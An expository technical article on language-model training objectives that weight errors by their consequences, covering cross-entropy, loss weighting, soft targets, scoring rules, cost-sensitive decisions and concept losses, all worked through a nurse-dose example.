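# Training objectives that weight language model errors by their consequences

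## How language models are scored in training, and where consequences could enter

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it by comparing those predictions with the actual text. The standard score depends only on the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next, so a model that gave a high probability to a harmless synonym can get the same score as one that gave a high probability to the opposite of the truth. Some researchers have tried to change this by altering the training objective (the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes) so that mistakes that would do more damage receive a larger penalty. What they can achieve depends a good deal on where in the calculation they account for damage and on what they count as damage.

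### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end, computes a new distribution and repeats.

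Training starts from text that already exists. At each position the model produces its probabilities, and a formula called cross-entropy turns them into a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$L = -\sum_{w} y(w)\,\log p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the model's probability for token $w$ and $y(w)$ is the target. In ordinary training the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token, so the loss reduces to $-\log p(w)$ for that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.916 when it is 0.4 and 2.303 when it is 0.1. The training program averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average.

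After each prediction, the training program discards the model's guess and continues from the writer's actual word, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. A wrong guess therefore never becomes part of the text used for later predictions. Even if the model gives most of its probability to a word that would reverse a fact, the next prediction starts from the correct word.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to more than 15 trillion tokens of text in the case of Llama 3.1 405B, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically instructions paired with good responses. It normally uses the same cross-entropy, computed only on the response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring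 answers more likely. The scorer might be a program that checks the result of a sum, or a model that imitates people's choices between pairs of answers.

Developers often alternate these stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open model known for its reasoning: a small round of fine-tuning, a large round of reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning on the best answers from the previous step, then reinforcement learning again. Nobody can grade 15 trillion tokens by hand for the harm a mistake would do, so anyone who wants to weight errors by consequence has to either compute the weights automatically or work in the later, smaller stages.

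### Two models with the same loss

Two models receive the sentence "After the patient's blood pressure fell, the nurse reduced the dose" only as far as "the nurse" and have to predict the next word. In this simplified example, only three words get any probability.

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| reduced (the observed word) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| lowered | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| increased | 0.1 | 0.5 |

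Both models have a loss of $-\log 0.4 = 0.916$. If each then writes its most likely word, model A produces a true sentence in slightly different words, and model B produces a sentence that reverses what happened to the dose.

The losses are equal, but the corrections that follow differ for reasons unrelated to the dose. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives each token a raw score. One step of training raises the score of the observed word in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its probability. In model A, this reduces the score of "lowered" by five times as much as the score of "increased". *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same result for the internal vector from which the model computes the scores. That vector moves toward the observed token's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of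 all the token vectors. The formula for this update has no separate term for meaning.

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting cross-entropy as a reward. The observed token gets a reward of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and every other token gets zero. For "reduced", the reward is 2.5 in both models. "Lowered" and "increased" lose probability only because the probability of "reduced" rises and the total must stay at 1.

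*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out that cross-entropy does not measure distance between outcomes, which is useful for a vocabulary because neighboring entries can have unrelated meanings. A loss should not treat token number 5,001 as a near miss for token number 5,000 just because their numbers are adjacent. Over many texts the synonym does get some credit, because some writers will have put "lowered" in the same place, but at this one position the standard loss does not separate A from B.

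Reversals of this kind occur in real output. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on summarizing reports on mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23 to 25 percent, and 45 percent of the hallucinations concerned the side of the vessel, left or right. One summary described a successful intervention as unsuccessful. Each of these mistakes can involve only a word or two in an otherwise accurate text.

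### Where consequences can enter

An objective can account for the difference between A and B at several points. The table applies each to the nurse example. The costs, weights and rewards are invented for illustration, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful. Lower values are better, except in the last row.

| Objective | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.916 |
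| Soft target: 0.7 for "reduced", 0.3 for "lowered" | 0.849 | 1.332 |
| Expected outcome cost: 10 for "increased", 0 for the others | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Position weight of 5 on this word | 4.581 | 4.581 |
| Cross-entropy plus unlikelihood loss on "increased" | 1.022 | 1.609 |
| Expected reward: +1 if true, −3 if false | 0.6 | −1.0 |

A soft target changes $y(w)$ by spreading the credit over several acceptable words instead of giving it all to the observed one, and model A now scores better. *Conceptizer* (2026) moves the target from tokens to concepts. Each token belongs to one or more concepts with certain weights, and a concept collects probability from all its members. If "reduced" and "lowered" belonged wholly to one concept, that concept would have a probability of 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in model B. A soft target cannot express how bad the unacceptable words are. "Increased" and "banana"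 both get no credit, although "banana" would do less harm because any reader would notice it.

To weight errors by their consequences, the objective needs an outcome cost, which is a number for how bad it is to say one thing when another is true. For numerical answers, the cost can be based on distance, since 51 milligrams is closer to 50 than 500 is. For words, someone has to specify the costs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about ten billion pairs of right and wrong tokens, and the cost of each pair also changes with the context. Wu and colleagues gave nonzero rewards to wrong tokens, but based them on rank. In one setting, every wrong token among the model's 100 most likely earned +0.1, and in another, every token outside the top 100 earned −0.1. Under either rule, "lowered" and "increased" would earn the same reward. The researchers aimed to improve reasoning after later reinforcement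 learning, and they tested for this with general benchmarks and mathematics problems.

A position weight is much easier to apply. It multiplies the loss at one place in the text, so that errors there have more influence on training. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this for air traffic control, with larger weights on the tokens that carry an altitude, a heading, a runway or an aircraft's callsign. But a position weight can't penalize a reversal more than a synonym. In the table, it multiplies both losses by five and leaves them equal. It may still prevent reversals, because a model trained more heavily on the verb should give more probability to "reduced" and less to all other words, synonyms included.

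Training can also penalize marked error spans. An annotator or a checking program marks words as wrong, and the objective lowers their probability, for instance with the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the marked word. For "increased", this adds 0.105 to model A's loss and 0.693 to model B's. A designer can scale the penalty to the severity of each error, provided that someone has first found the error and judged how serious it is.

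The last place where consequences could enter is the reward for a whole answer. A scorer that reads the complete text can recognize the reversal however the model words it, including "the nurse gave a larger dose", where no single token is the false one. It can also assign a score to abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. Suppose a true sentence earns 1, a false one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has a better expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. Model A, which is right with probability 0.9, should answer, and model B, at 0.5, should abstain. If false sentences carried no penalty, model B should always guess.

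Scores for whole answers reflect the preferences of the people who set them. Jurafsky and Martin adapt pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences. For the question "What is malaria?", raters chose a correct explanation over "I don't know what malaria is". That choice is reasonable, but training on it also discourages a model from admitting ignorance. In another pair, on whether ketchup is a smoothie, the chosen answer is false, because it only had to be preferred to the other answer.

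### Informative, unreliable or harmful

Most of these methods need a measure of which words or statements matter, which papers tend to call "importance". The term covers at least three quantities: how informative a word is, how likely the model is to get it wrong, and how much harm an error could do. For example, a model might draft the note "On Tuesday, nurse Achterberg reduced the dose" from a recorded conversation. The surname is the most informative word because it is rare and hard to guess. The day may be the most likely mistake if the speakers mentioned several. The verb is common and probably clear in the recording, but reversing its meaning could injure the patient. A weight based on one of these quantities can easily miss the other two.

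In *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, Li, Larson and Leach (2026) use "importance" to mean informativeness. They weight the loss by TF-IDF, a measure from document search that multiplies the number of times a word occurs in its passage by a factor that grows as fewer other passages contain it. In their memorization experiments, which used a comparison set of 128 passages, this factor is 1 for a word found in all of them and about 5.2 for a word found in only one. "Reduced" and "increased" get the same factor if they occur in equally many passages. The scheme may also favor rare words less reliably than Li and colleagues suggest, because a "the" that occurs twelve times in a passage gets a weight of 12, more than twice that of a rare name that occurs once. The weighted loss shortened the stretches of training text that models repeated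 verbatim by 14 percent on average across five models with a light form of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tested summaries and question answering, but they did not grade errors by the harm they would do.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) weights each token in an answer by its "semantic importance", which it takes from a model trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Tokens that carry the factual claim get more weight than tokens that vary freely between paraphrases. The method then uses these weights to average the language model's uncertainty over the answer. This is a sensible way to estimate unreliability, the chance that a statement is false, but it doesn't measure the consequences of a false statement.

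Only severity, the harm an error would do, concerns consequences. The EU's AI Act separates severity from probability in its definition of risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Chang and colleagues make the same distinction, explaining that their weights represent how critical a piece of information is, not the probability of an accident.

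The most frequent errors need not be the most severe. Clinicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reviewed 356 notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded visits. They found accidental omissions in 64 notes and hallucinations in 41. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, they rated the omissions in 7 notes and the hallucinations in 9 at 4 or 5, meaning potentially serious harm if nobody corrected the draft. The difference between 7 and 9 is too small to show which type is more often severe, but most of the errors were mild. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* likewise found that individual errors in summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had a low potential for harm on average. An objective that weights every error equally will therefore mostly reflect errors that hardly matter, and the total error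 rate could fall without any reduction in dangerous errors.

Severity scores can distinguish models with equal error rates, but they do not necessarily measure consequences. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 open models from 0 to 4 and found pairs with equal error rates but very different distributions of severity. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6 percent of questions. Wang's fitted slopes for the upper part of the scale imply that each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B. The comparison is somewhat fragile, since the ranking of models changed a great deal when Wang used a coarser scale. The highest scores are for confident invention, so an invented anecdote about a poet would score above a misleading error about a dose, regardless of how either affected the reader.

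*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checks medical answers for language that could lead to harm if a patient acted on it, such as treatment instructions or statements about urgency. It deliberately does not assess whether the answer is correct, so it can count a sound instruction to reduce a dose as risky. A harmful factual error has to be both false and harmful, and a measure that covers only one of these can improve while such errors stay as common as before. For each of the eight cases that follow, we therefore need to establish which of the three quantities the objective weights, and whether the researchers counted harmful errors or reported some other score.

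## What weighting the loss can and cannot change

The two models that disagreed about the nurse had equal losses because the calculation used a single text. Training averages the loss over a great many. Suppose that in similar contexts the next word is "reduced" in 50 percent of the texts, "lowered" in 45 percent and "increased" in 5 percent. Model A gives these words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so its average loss is

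$$-0.50\log 0.4-0.45\log 0.5-0.05\log 0.1\approx 0.89$$

Model B gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and its average loss is 1.53. With enough texts, the standard loss separates the synonym from the reversal without any information about doses or harm. Anyone arguing for a different objective therefore has to start from the errors that ordinary training would still leave.

### What the standard loss already rewards

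A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Cross-entropy is the classical logarithmic score with its sign reversed, and it has this property. To see why, let $g(w)$ be the share of texts in which word $w$ comes next and $p(w)$ the model's probability. The average loss splits into two parts:

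$$-\sum_w g(w)\log p(w)=-\sum_w g(w)\log g(w)+\sum_w g(w)\log\frac{g(w)}{p(w)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the texts, about 0.86 here, and no model can reduce it. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when $p$ equals $g$ and positive otherwise. It is 0.03 for model A and 0.67 for model B. The best possible model would therefore say "increased" in exactly 5 percent of these contexts. (It matches the texts, which may differ from the facts. If some writers recorded the wrong direction, the best possible model repeats their mistake at the same rate.)

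*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument from words to meanings. If a model puts 70 percent of its probability on answers with one meaning, but that meaning is right less than 70 percent of the time, moving some probability away from all of those answers would lower the loss. The paper conjectures that training should find this easy improvement if the model has some internal estimate of its confidence in a meaning before it writes the answer. Otherwise, the probabilities may be poorly calibrated.

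Gneiting and Raftery argue that the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones as the sample grows. This assumes a lot of data and a model that can represent the truth, and real models can be far from that limit. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) checked whether pretrained models keep their predictions consistent under negation. For example, "alcohol" should be a likely ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and an unlikely one when "not" is removed. The models did poorly on tests of this kind, and on some, larger models did worse than smaller ones.

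The average loss is also a fairly coarse measure of how close a model has come. When Wu and colleagues changed the rewards for right and wrong tokens, their models ended with similar perplexity (a rescaled average loss), although some spread their probability much more widely than others. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) split the loss into three parts and compared 32 models. Only the part that depends on how high the model ranks the correct token fell reliably with size, and its share of the total shrank as models grew. Teacher forcing adds a further gap between training and use. A deployed model continues from its own output, so its errors accumulate, as *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes.

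I would make a narrower complaint about cross-entropy than the nurse example suggests. A model that minimized it perfectly would already treat synonyms and reversals differently. But a model with limited data or capacity will still make some errors, and the standard loss does not favor harmless errors over harmful ones.

### Weights on contexts and weights on words

A weight can depend on the context (the text before the prediction) or on the word that actually comes next.

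When the weight $a(x)$ depends only on the context $x$, that context contributes $a(x)$ times the sum above to the total loss. Multiplying a quantity by a positive number does not change where its minimum is, so $p=g$ is still the best prediction there. A fully flexible model can reach this minimum in every context separately, so its optimum is the same whether the weight is 1, 5 or 500.

Now let the weight $a(w)$ depend on the observed word. The average loss becomes

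$$-\sum_w a(w)\,g(w)\log p(w)$$

Dividing $a(w)g(w)$ by its total turns it into a probability distribution, and the expression is then an ordinary cross-entropy against that new distribution. The optimum is therefore

$$p(w)=\frac{a(w)\,g(w)}{\sum_v a(v)\,g(v)}$$

With a weight of 10 on "increased" and 1 on the other two words, multiplying each word's probability by its weight gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.50, which add up to 1.45. Dividing by this total raises the probability of "increased" from 5 percent to 34.5 percent. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same effect in weather and economic forecasts.

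Weighting makes the model output "increased" more often but gives it no new information about when the nurse increased the dose. If the texts are true and the model samples words from its probabilities, it misses a real increase in 3.3 percent of all cases, down from 4.75 percent, but wrongly outputs "increased" in 32.8 percent, up from 4.75 percent. The total error rate rises from 9.5 to 36 percent.

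Position weights can act as weights on the context or on the observed word. If every verb gets the same weight and only verbs are plausible at that point, the designer has in effect weighted the context. Weighting numbers or rare names weights the observed word wherever the writer could have put something else, so the designer should expect more numbers and rare names in the output.

Lerch and colleagues show that a weight that counts only extreme outcomes can favor forecasters who always predict them. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with one they had deliberately shifted upward. On all outcomes, the ideal forecast had a logarithmic score of 1.22 and the shifted one 5.90, where lower is better. When they counted only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the shifted forecast scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30 for the ideal one.

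The censored likelihood score, one of the remedies that Lerch and colleagues discuss, emphasizes one outcome without this distortion by adding a matching term for cases in which the outcome did not occur. With full weight on "increased" and none on the other words, the loss is $-\log p(\text{increased})$ if the text says "increased" and $-\log(1-p(\text{increased}))$ if it says anything else. The optimal probability of "increased" is still 5 percent. When the text says "reduced", the score is the unlikelihood loss on "increased", so even in a single text it penalizes probability on the reversal but not on the synonym. A designer could add this score to cross-entropy without changing the optimum.

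Weighting the loss does not change the optimum, so it can only help models that fall short of it. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) notes that changing the emphasis may reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasts, even though the true distribution scores best either way. How much this helps in practice is disputed. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the plain logarithmic score was at least as good as weighted scores at detecting which of two forecasts was better. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that a weighted score is useful when only some outcomes matter, for example when a forecast is good on those and bad elsewhere. These papers are about judging forecasts, and a score that helps to choose between finished models may not help to train one.

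### Learning first and applying costs afterward

The rival approach, which Elkan (2001) recommends in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to learn the probabilities from the data as they are and use outcome costs only when choosing what to do. For each possible choice, one multiplies the cost of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the choice with the lowest total. The best choice can be to act as if something were true when it probably is not, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

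Suppose the loss is 20 for writing "reduced" when the nurse increased the dose, 1 for the opposite mistake, and 0.3 for flagging the doubt so that somebody checks. The probability of an increase is 5 percent.

| What the note contains | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always "reduced" | 0.05 × 20 = 1.00 |
| A word drawn from the unweighted probabilities | 1.00 |
| A word drawn after tenfold weighting of "increased" | 0.98 |
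| Always "increased" | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| A flag | 0.30 |

The flag has by far the lowest expected harm. It is the best choice whenever the probability of an increase is between 1.5 and 70 percent. The tenfold weight hardly reduces the expected harm, because it replaces a few serious errors with many minor ones.

Weighting can sometimes reproduce the cost-based choice. Elkan proves how to adjust the proportions of two classes in the training data so that a standard classifier makes the right decisions for given costs. In the nurse example, a weight of 20 on "increased" would raise its probability to 51.3 percent. A model that always writes its most likely word would then choose it, which is the right choice under these costs if there is no flag. But the costs are fixed during training, so a hospital with different costs would need a different model, and the weight does not introduce the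 flag. Elkan also found that changing the proportions had little effect on Bayesian methods and decision trees, the classifiers common at the time.

For whole texts, the corresponding method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The model writes many candidate outputs, and a program calculates the average penalty for each candidate if the others were true, then picks the one with the lowest average. If 10 of 20 drafts say "reduced", 9 say "lowered" and 1 says "increased", the penalties above average 1.00 for "reduced" and 0.95 for "increased", as in the table. The program can add a flagged version to the candidates, because the model may never write one unprompted.

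This takes 20 drafts instead of one and can still miss rare possibilities. In 36 percent of such batches, no draft would contain "increased", so "reduced" would appear risk-free.

The larger weakness is that the decision depends on accurate probabilities. If the model gives an increase a probability of 1 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, "reduced" appears to have an expected loss of 0.2, less than that of the flag. The note will then contain "reduced", though its true expected loss is 1.00. *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* warns that such estimates have often proved inaccurate. The problem is worse for errors with severe consequences, because the decision then depends on differences between small probabilities, where the model has seen the fewest examples.

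Research on decisions under uncertainty has compared the two approaches directly, but with ordinary statistical models, not language models. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows that fitting the model first and deciding afterward works better when the model can represent the truth and there is enough data, while training directly on the consequences of decisions works better when the model cannot represent the truth. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, add that fitting first can keep its advantage when the model is only slightly wrong. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes models that can represent the truth as rare in practice, so the choice depends on how wrong the model is, and nobody has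 a good way to measure that for a language model.

### Weights that wear off

Even a weight that should change the result may lose its effect during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each. They reduced the weight of one class to produce 17 weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained from nine random starting points at each ratio. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test pictures the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), that number no longer had a clear relation to the weights.

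On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture. Networks with the same loss weights but different random starting points agreed in 78 percent of cases. The comparison favors the first figure, because Byrd and Lipton calculated it from majority votes over the nine runs, which are less noisy than single runs. Still, a 256-fold weight seems to have changed the predictions about as little as a different starting point did.

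They found the same pattern in text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to detect whether two sentences are paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs on a task like this, but with the more extreme weights, the proportion of pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle.

The explanation starts from the fact that these networks can classify every training example correctly. After that, they can keep lowering the loss simply by making their scores larger. If $m$ is the lead of the right class over the wrong one, the loss on an example is then about $e^{-m}$. A weight of 256 changes this to

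$$256\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-5.5)}$$

which is the same as shortening the lead by 5.5. That is a lot when leads are around 5 and very little when they have grown to several hundred.

Xu, Ye and Ruan proved a version of this for linear models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training approaches the same boundary for any choice of weights, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. If the classes overlap, the weights help determine the boundary.

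Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' loss of effect to the loss function instead of the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls like $1/m$. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the lead by 256, however large the lead grows. On two image datasets, with networks that fitted all their training data, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 percent in test accuracy. Stopping training early also restored some of the weights' effect.

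Byrd and Lipton had already found that penalizing large parameters restores part of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. They were uneasy about this remedy because the effect of a loss weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the consequences of errors.

In language model pretraining, the same few words can precede both "reduced" and "increased", and the model sees most texts only a few times, so it cannot fit all of them perfectly. I expect weights to keep their effect there, including the unwanted effect of making the model produce the weighted words more often. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples for many epochs is closer to the cats and dogs case. A weighted model that differs from an unweighted one after three epochs might look much like it after a hundred, so anyone who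 reports a benefit from weighting should also report when training stopped.

### Where weighting should still help

Limited capacity is the clearest case. Suppose a small model cannot tell two contexts apart, and "reduced" is right in 90 percent of texts in the first and 30 percent in the second. If the contexts are equally common, the best single probability is 60 percent. A weight of 5 on the first context moves it to 80 percent:

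$$\frac{5\times 0.9+1\times 0.3}{6}=0.8$$

The prediction error has fallen from 30 points to 10 in the first context and risen from 30 to 50 in the second. This is a good trade if mistakes in the first context injure patients and mistakes in the second only annoy people. A fair test of weighting therefore has to report the errors in the low-weight contexts too, where we should expect an increase.

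Short fine-tuning is another promising case, because training stops before the effect of the weights fades. But the right weight may be larger than the conventional one, which is the ratio of common to rare examples. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied retraining a model's last layer on limited data to reduce the worst class's error rate. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the examples, the conventional weight is 4. With one adjustable parameter for every five examples, their formula gives 7. Above two parameters for every five examples, no weight can equalize the two classes' error rates. The formula assumes idealized data and a squared loss, but in their experiments on photographs, the best weight was also larger when there were fewer examples.

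Weighting has a different benefit when targets are noisy, because it can correct what the model learns. Suppose five texts in a hundred say "increased", and four of those five are transcription errors. If a checker finds all four and gives them a weight of zero, the share of "increased" falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, which is the correct rate among the reliable texts. If the checker finds only two, the share falls to 3.1 percent.

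This works only if each text's weight follows its reliability. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the labels in their picture data and weighted whole classes as before. The weights still had little effect, since the network could memorize the wrong labels along with the right ones. Removing examples from one class did change the network's predictions. Deleting a doubtful example may therefore be safer than giving it a small weight when a model trains long enough to memorize its data.

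## Giving credit for synonyms

A soft target gives some credit to words other than the one in the text, whereas a weight only changes how much a prediction counts. If the text has "reduced", for example, "lowered" gets some credit too. Researchers have tried soft targets since 2016, and the earliest versions assigned credit without regard to meaning. All of them address the synonym in the nurse example, which is the harmless error, but their effect on the reversal depends on which words get credit.

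### From equal credit to similar words

The oldest version is label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the credit away from the observed word and spreads it evenly over all $K$ words in the vocabulary:

$$y_{LS}(w)=(1-\alpha)\,y(w)+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

*Language Model Prior for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) explains that label smoothing is meant to discourage overconfident predictions and that it pushes a model to give equal probability to all wrong words. With $\alpha=0.1$ and only three words, "reduced" gets a target of 0.933 and the other two get 0.033 each. Models A and B from the nurse example then both have a loss of 0.955, because their probabilities for "lowered" and "increased" are swapped and the formula gives those words the same credit.

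Later methods distribute the credit by similarity, measured by how closely two words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, point in the same direction. In *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models* (2018), a word's credit rises with its similarity to the observed word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed a variant called D2GPo in *Data-Dependent Gaussian Prior Objective for Language Generation*. It ranks the vocabulary by similarity to the observed word, lets the credit fall along a bell curve, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's probabilities depart from that curve. They reported better translations, summaries, stories and image captions. Saha, Das and Srihari (2021) applied similarity-based credit to dialogue in *Similarity Based Label Smoothing For Dialogue Generation* and outperformed standard label smoothing on two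 collections of conversations.

The problem is that embeddings learned from text reflect the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in similar contexts. "Reduced" and "increased" can both appear between "the nurse" and "the dose", and both occur with prices, speeds and risks. Their embeddings therefore tend to be close, possibly closer than those of "reduced" and a rare synonym such as "curtailed".

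A similarity-based target could therefore reward words that reverse the meaning. In the earlier example, the texts said "reduced" in 50 percent of cases, "lowered" in 45 percent and "increased" in 5 percent. Suppose the target gives 80 percent of the credit to the observed word and 10 percent to each of the other two. The model that minimizes the new loss would then output "increased" in 13.5 percent of cases, nearly three times as often as the texts. A similarity score alone does not prevent this. The 80-10-10 split is invented, and the actual effect would depend on how much credit antonyms get in practice.

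*Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems* (2020) gives credit to other sentences from the training set that a pretrained model rates as similar to the observed one. Comparing whole sentences may still give credit to serious errors, because "The nurse increased the dose" differs from "The nurse reduced the dose" by only one word but means the opposite.

### Crediting a set of words

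Concept losses replace degrees of similarity with a list of words that could stand in for the observed one. There are two ways to turn such a list $T$ into a loss, and they behave quite differently. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, average the logarithms of the words' probabilities:

$$L_{\text{average}}=-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\log p(t)$$

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, add up the probabilities first:

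$$L_{\text{pooled}}=-\log\sum_{t\in T}p(t)$$

The table applies to models A and B, with "reduced" and "lowered" on the list, and to a model C that strongly prefers "reduced".

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "reduced" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Probability of "lowered" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "increased" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Averaged loss | 0.805 | 1.609 | 2.361 |
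| Pooled loss | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| Pooled loss with "increased" wrongly on the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged loss is lowest when all listed words are equally likely, so it penalizes model C for neglecting "lowered". It ranks C below B, although B reverses the dose five times as often. The pooled loss depends only on the total probability of the listed words, so it better fits the idea that wording doesn't matter. But it relies completely on the list. If the list includes "increased", the loss no longer distinguishes a correct sentence from a reversed one.

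Even with a perfect list, the pooled loss does less to prevent reversals than the pooled column suggests. One training step with the pooled loss lowers the raw score of "increased" by exactly as much as a step with the standard loss. The difference is in the score of "lowered", which in model A rises by 0.056 instead of falling by 0.5. A perfect model would still give "increased" a probability of 5 percent, with the other 95 percent shared between "reduced" and "lowered". If a concept loss reduces reversals, it must do so indirectly, perhaps because a limited model learns more from getting the meaning right than from guessing the exact word.

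Iyer and colleagues define synonyms loosely. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 sentences at a time from YouTube comments, arXiv abstracts and New York Times abstracts, and gave credit only for alternatives to nouns. Their synonyms for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie". If someone ate a cake, saying that they ate a pie is false, but the model still gets credit for it. A second set of lists contains broader terms, such as "dessert", which keep the sentence true but make it vaguer.

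The results were mixed. On YouTube comments, models trained with the averaged loss on broader terms had a perplexity of 333, against 85 for ordinary training on the same data (lower is better). Models trained on copies of each sentence with the noun swapped scored 90 to 92. Iyer and colleagues then fine-tuned all their models on seven classification tasks and concluded that concept training did better throughout. On detecting fake news, the task closest to factual accuracy, the best concept model scored 71.8 percent and the best ordinary one 71.3. That difference could easily be luck, because they had trained 32 concept models and only 8 ordinary ones.

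Zhang and colleagues extended the lists to verbs and adjectives and drew them from the model's 100 most likely next tokens for each observed word. To filter these tokens, they either prompted an instruction-following version of the model to pick the synonyms or kept up to ten words of the same part of speech whose embeddings in that context had a similarity of at least 0.75 with that of the observed word.

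The embedding filter has no separate check for antonyms, and it lets many words through. For the Qwen and Falcon models, it kept about eight words on average and found at least one for more than 96 percent of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Few words have eight one-token synonyms in a given sentence, so many of these probably fit the sentence without being synonyms. People spot-checked the lists, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many antonyms the checkers found.

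### How *Conceptizer* assigns credit

*Conceptizer*, by Haoran Zheng and Chen Shani, puts far more work into the lists. It collects up to 25 sentences from educational web pages for each noun, verb and adjective. Two language models and WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, supply possible replacements for the word. A third language model then keeps only those that preserve the sentence's meaning. It is instructed to drop antonyms and broader or narrower terms.

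The paper's running example is the phrase "practice the following sun safety tips". Before further training, Llama 1B assigns a probability of 32.1 percent to both "safety" and "protection" after "sun", but the standard loss lowers the score of "protection" as if it were wrong. Of 43 proposed replacements for "safety", the judging model kept "protection", "prevention" and "care".

Each replacement gets a weight that depends on how often it survived across all the sentences with "safety". If it was a candidate in $n$ sentences and the judging model kept it in $k$, the weight is

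$$r=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

"Protection" survived in 25 of 25 sentences and gets 0.96. "Prevention" survived in 4 of 6 and gets 0.63, and "care" survived in 2 of 25 and gets 0.11. "Safety" itself always gets 1. Dividing each number by the total, 2.70, gives shares of 37 percent for "safety", 36 percent for "protection", 23 percent for "prevention" and 4 percent for "care".

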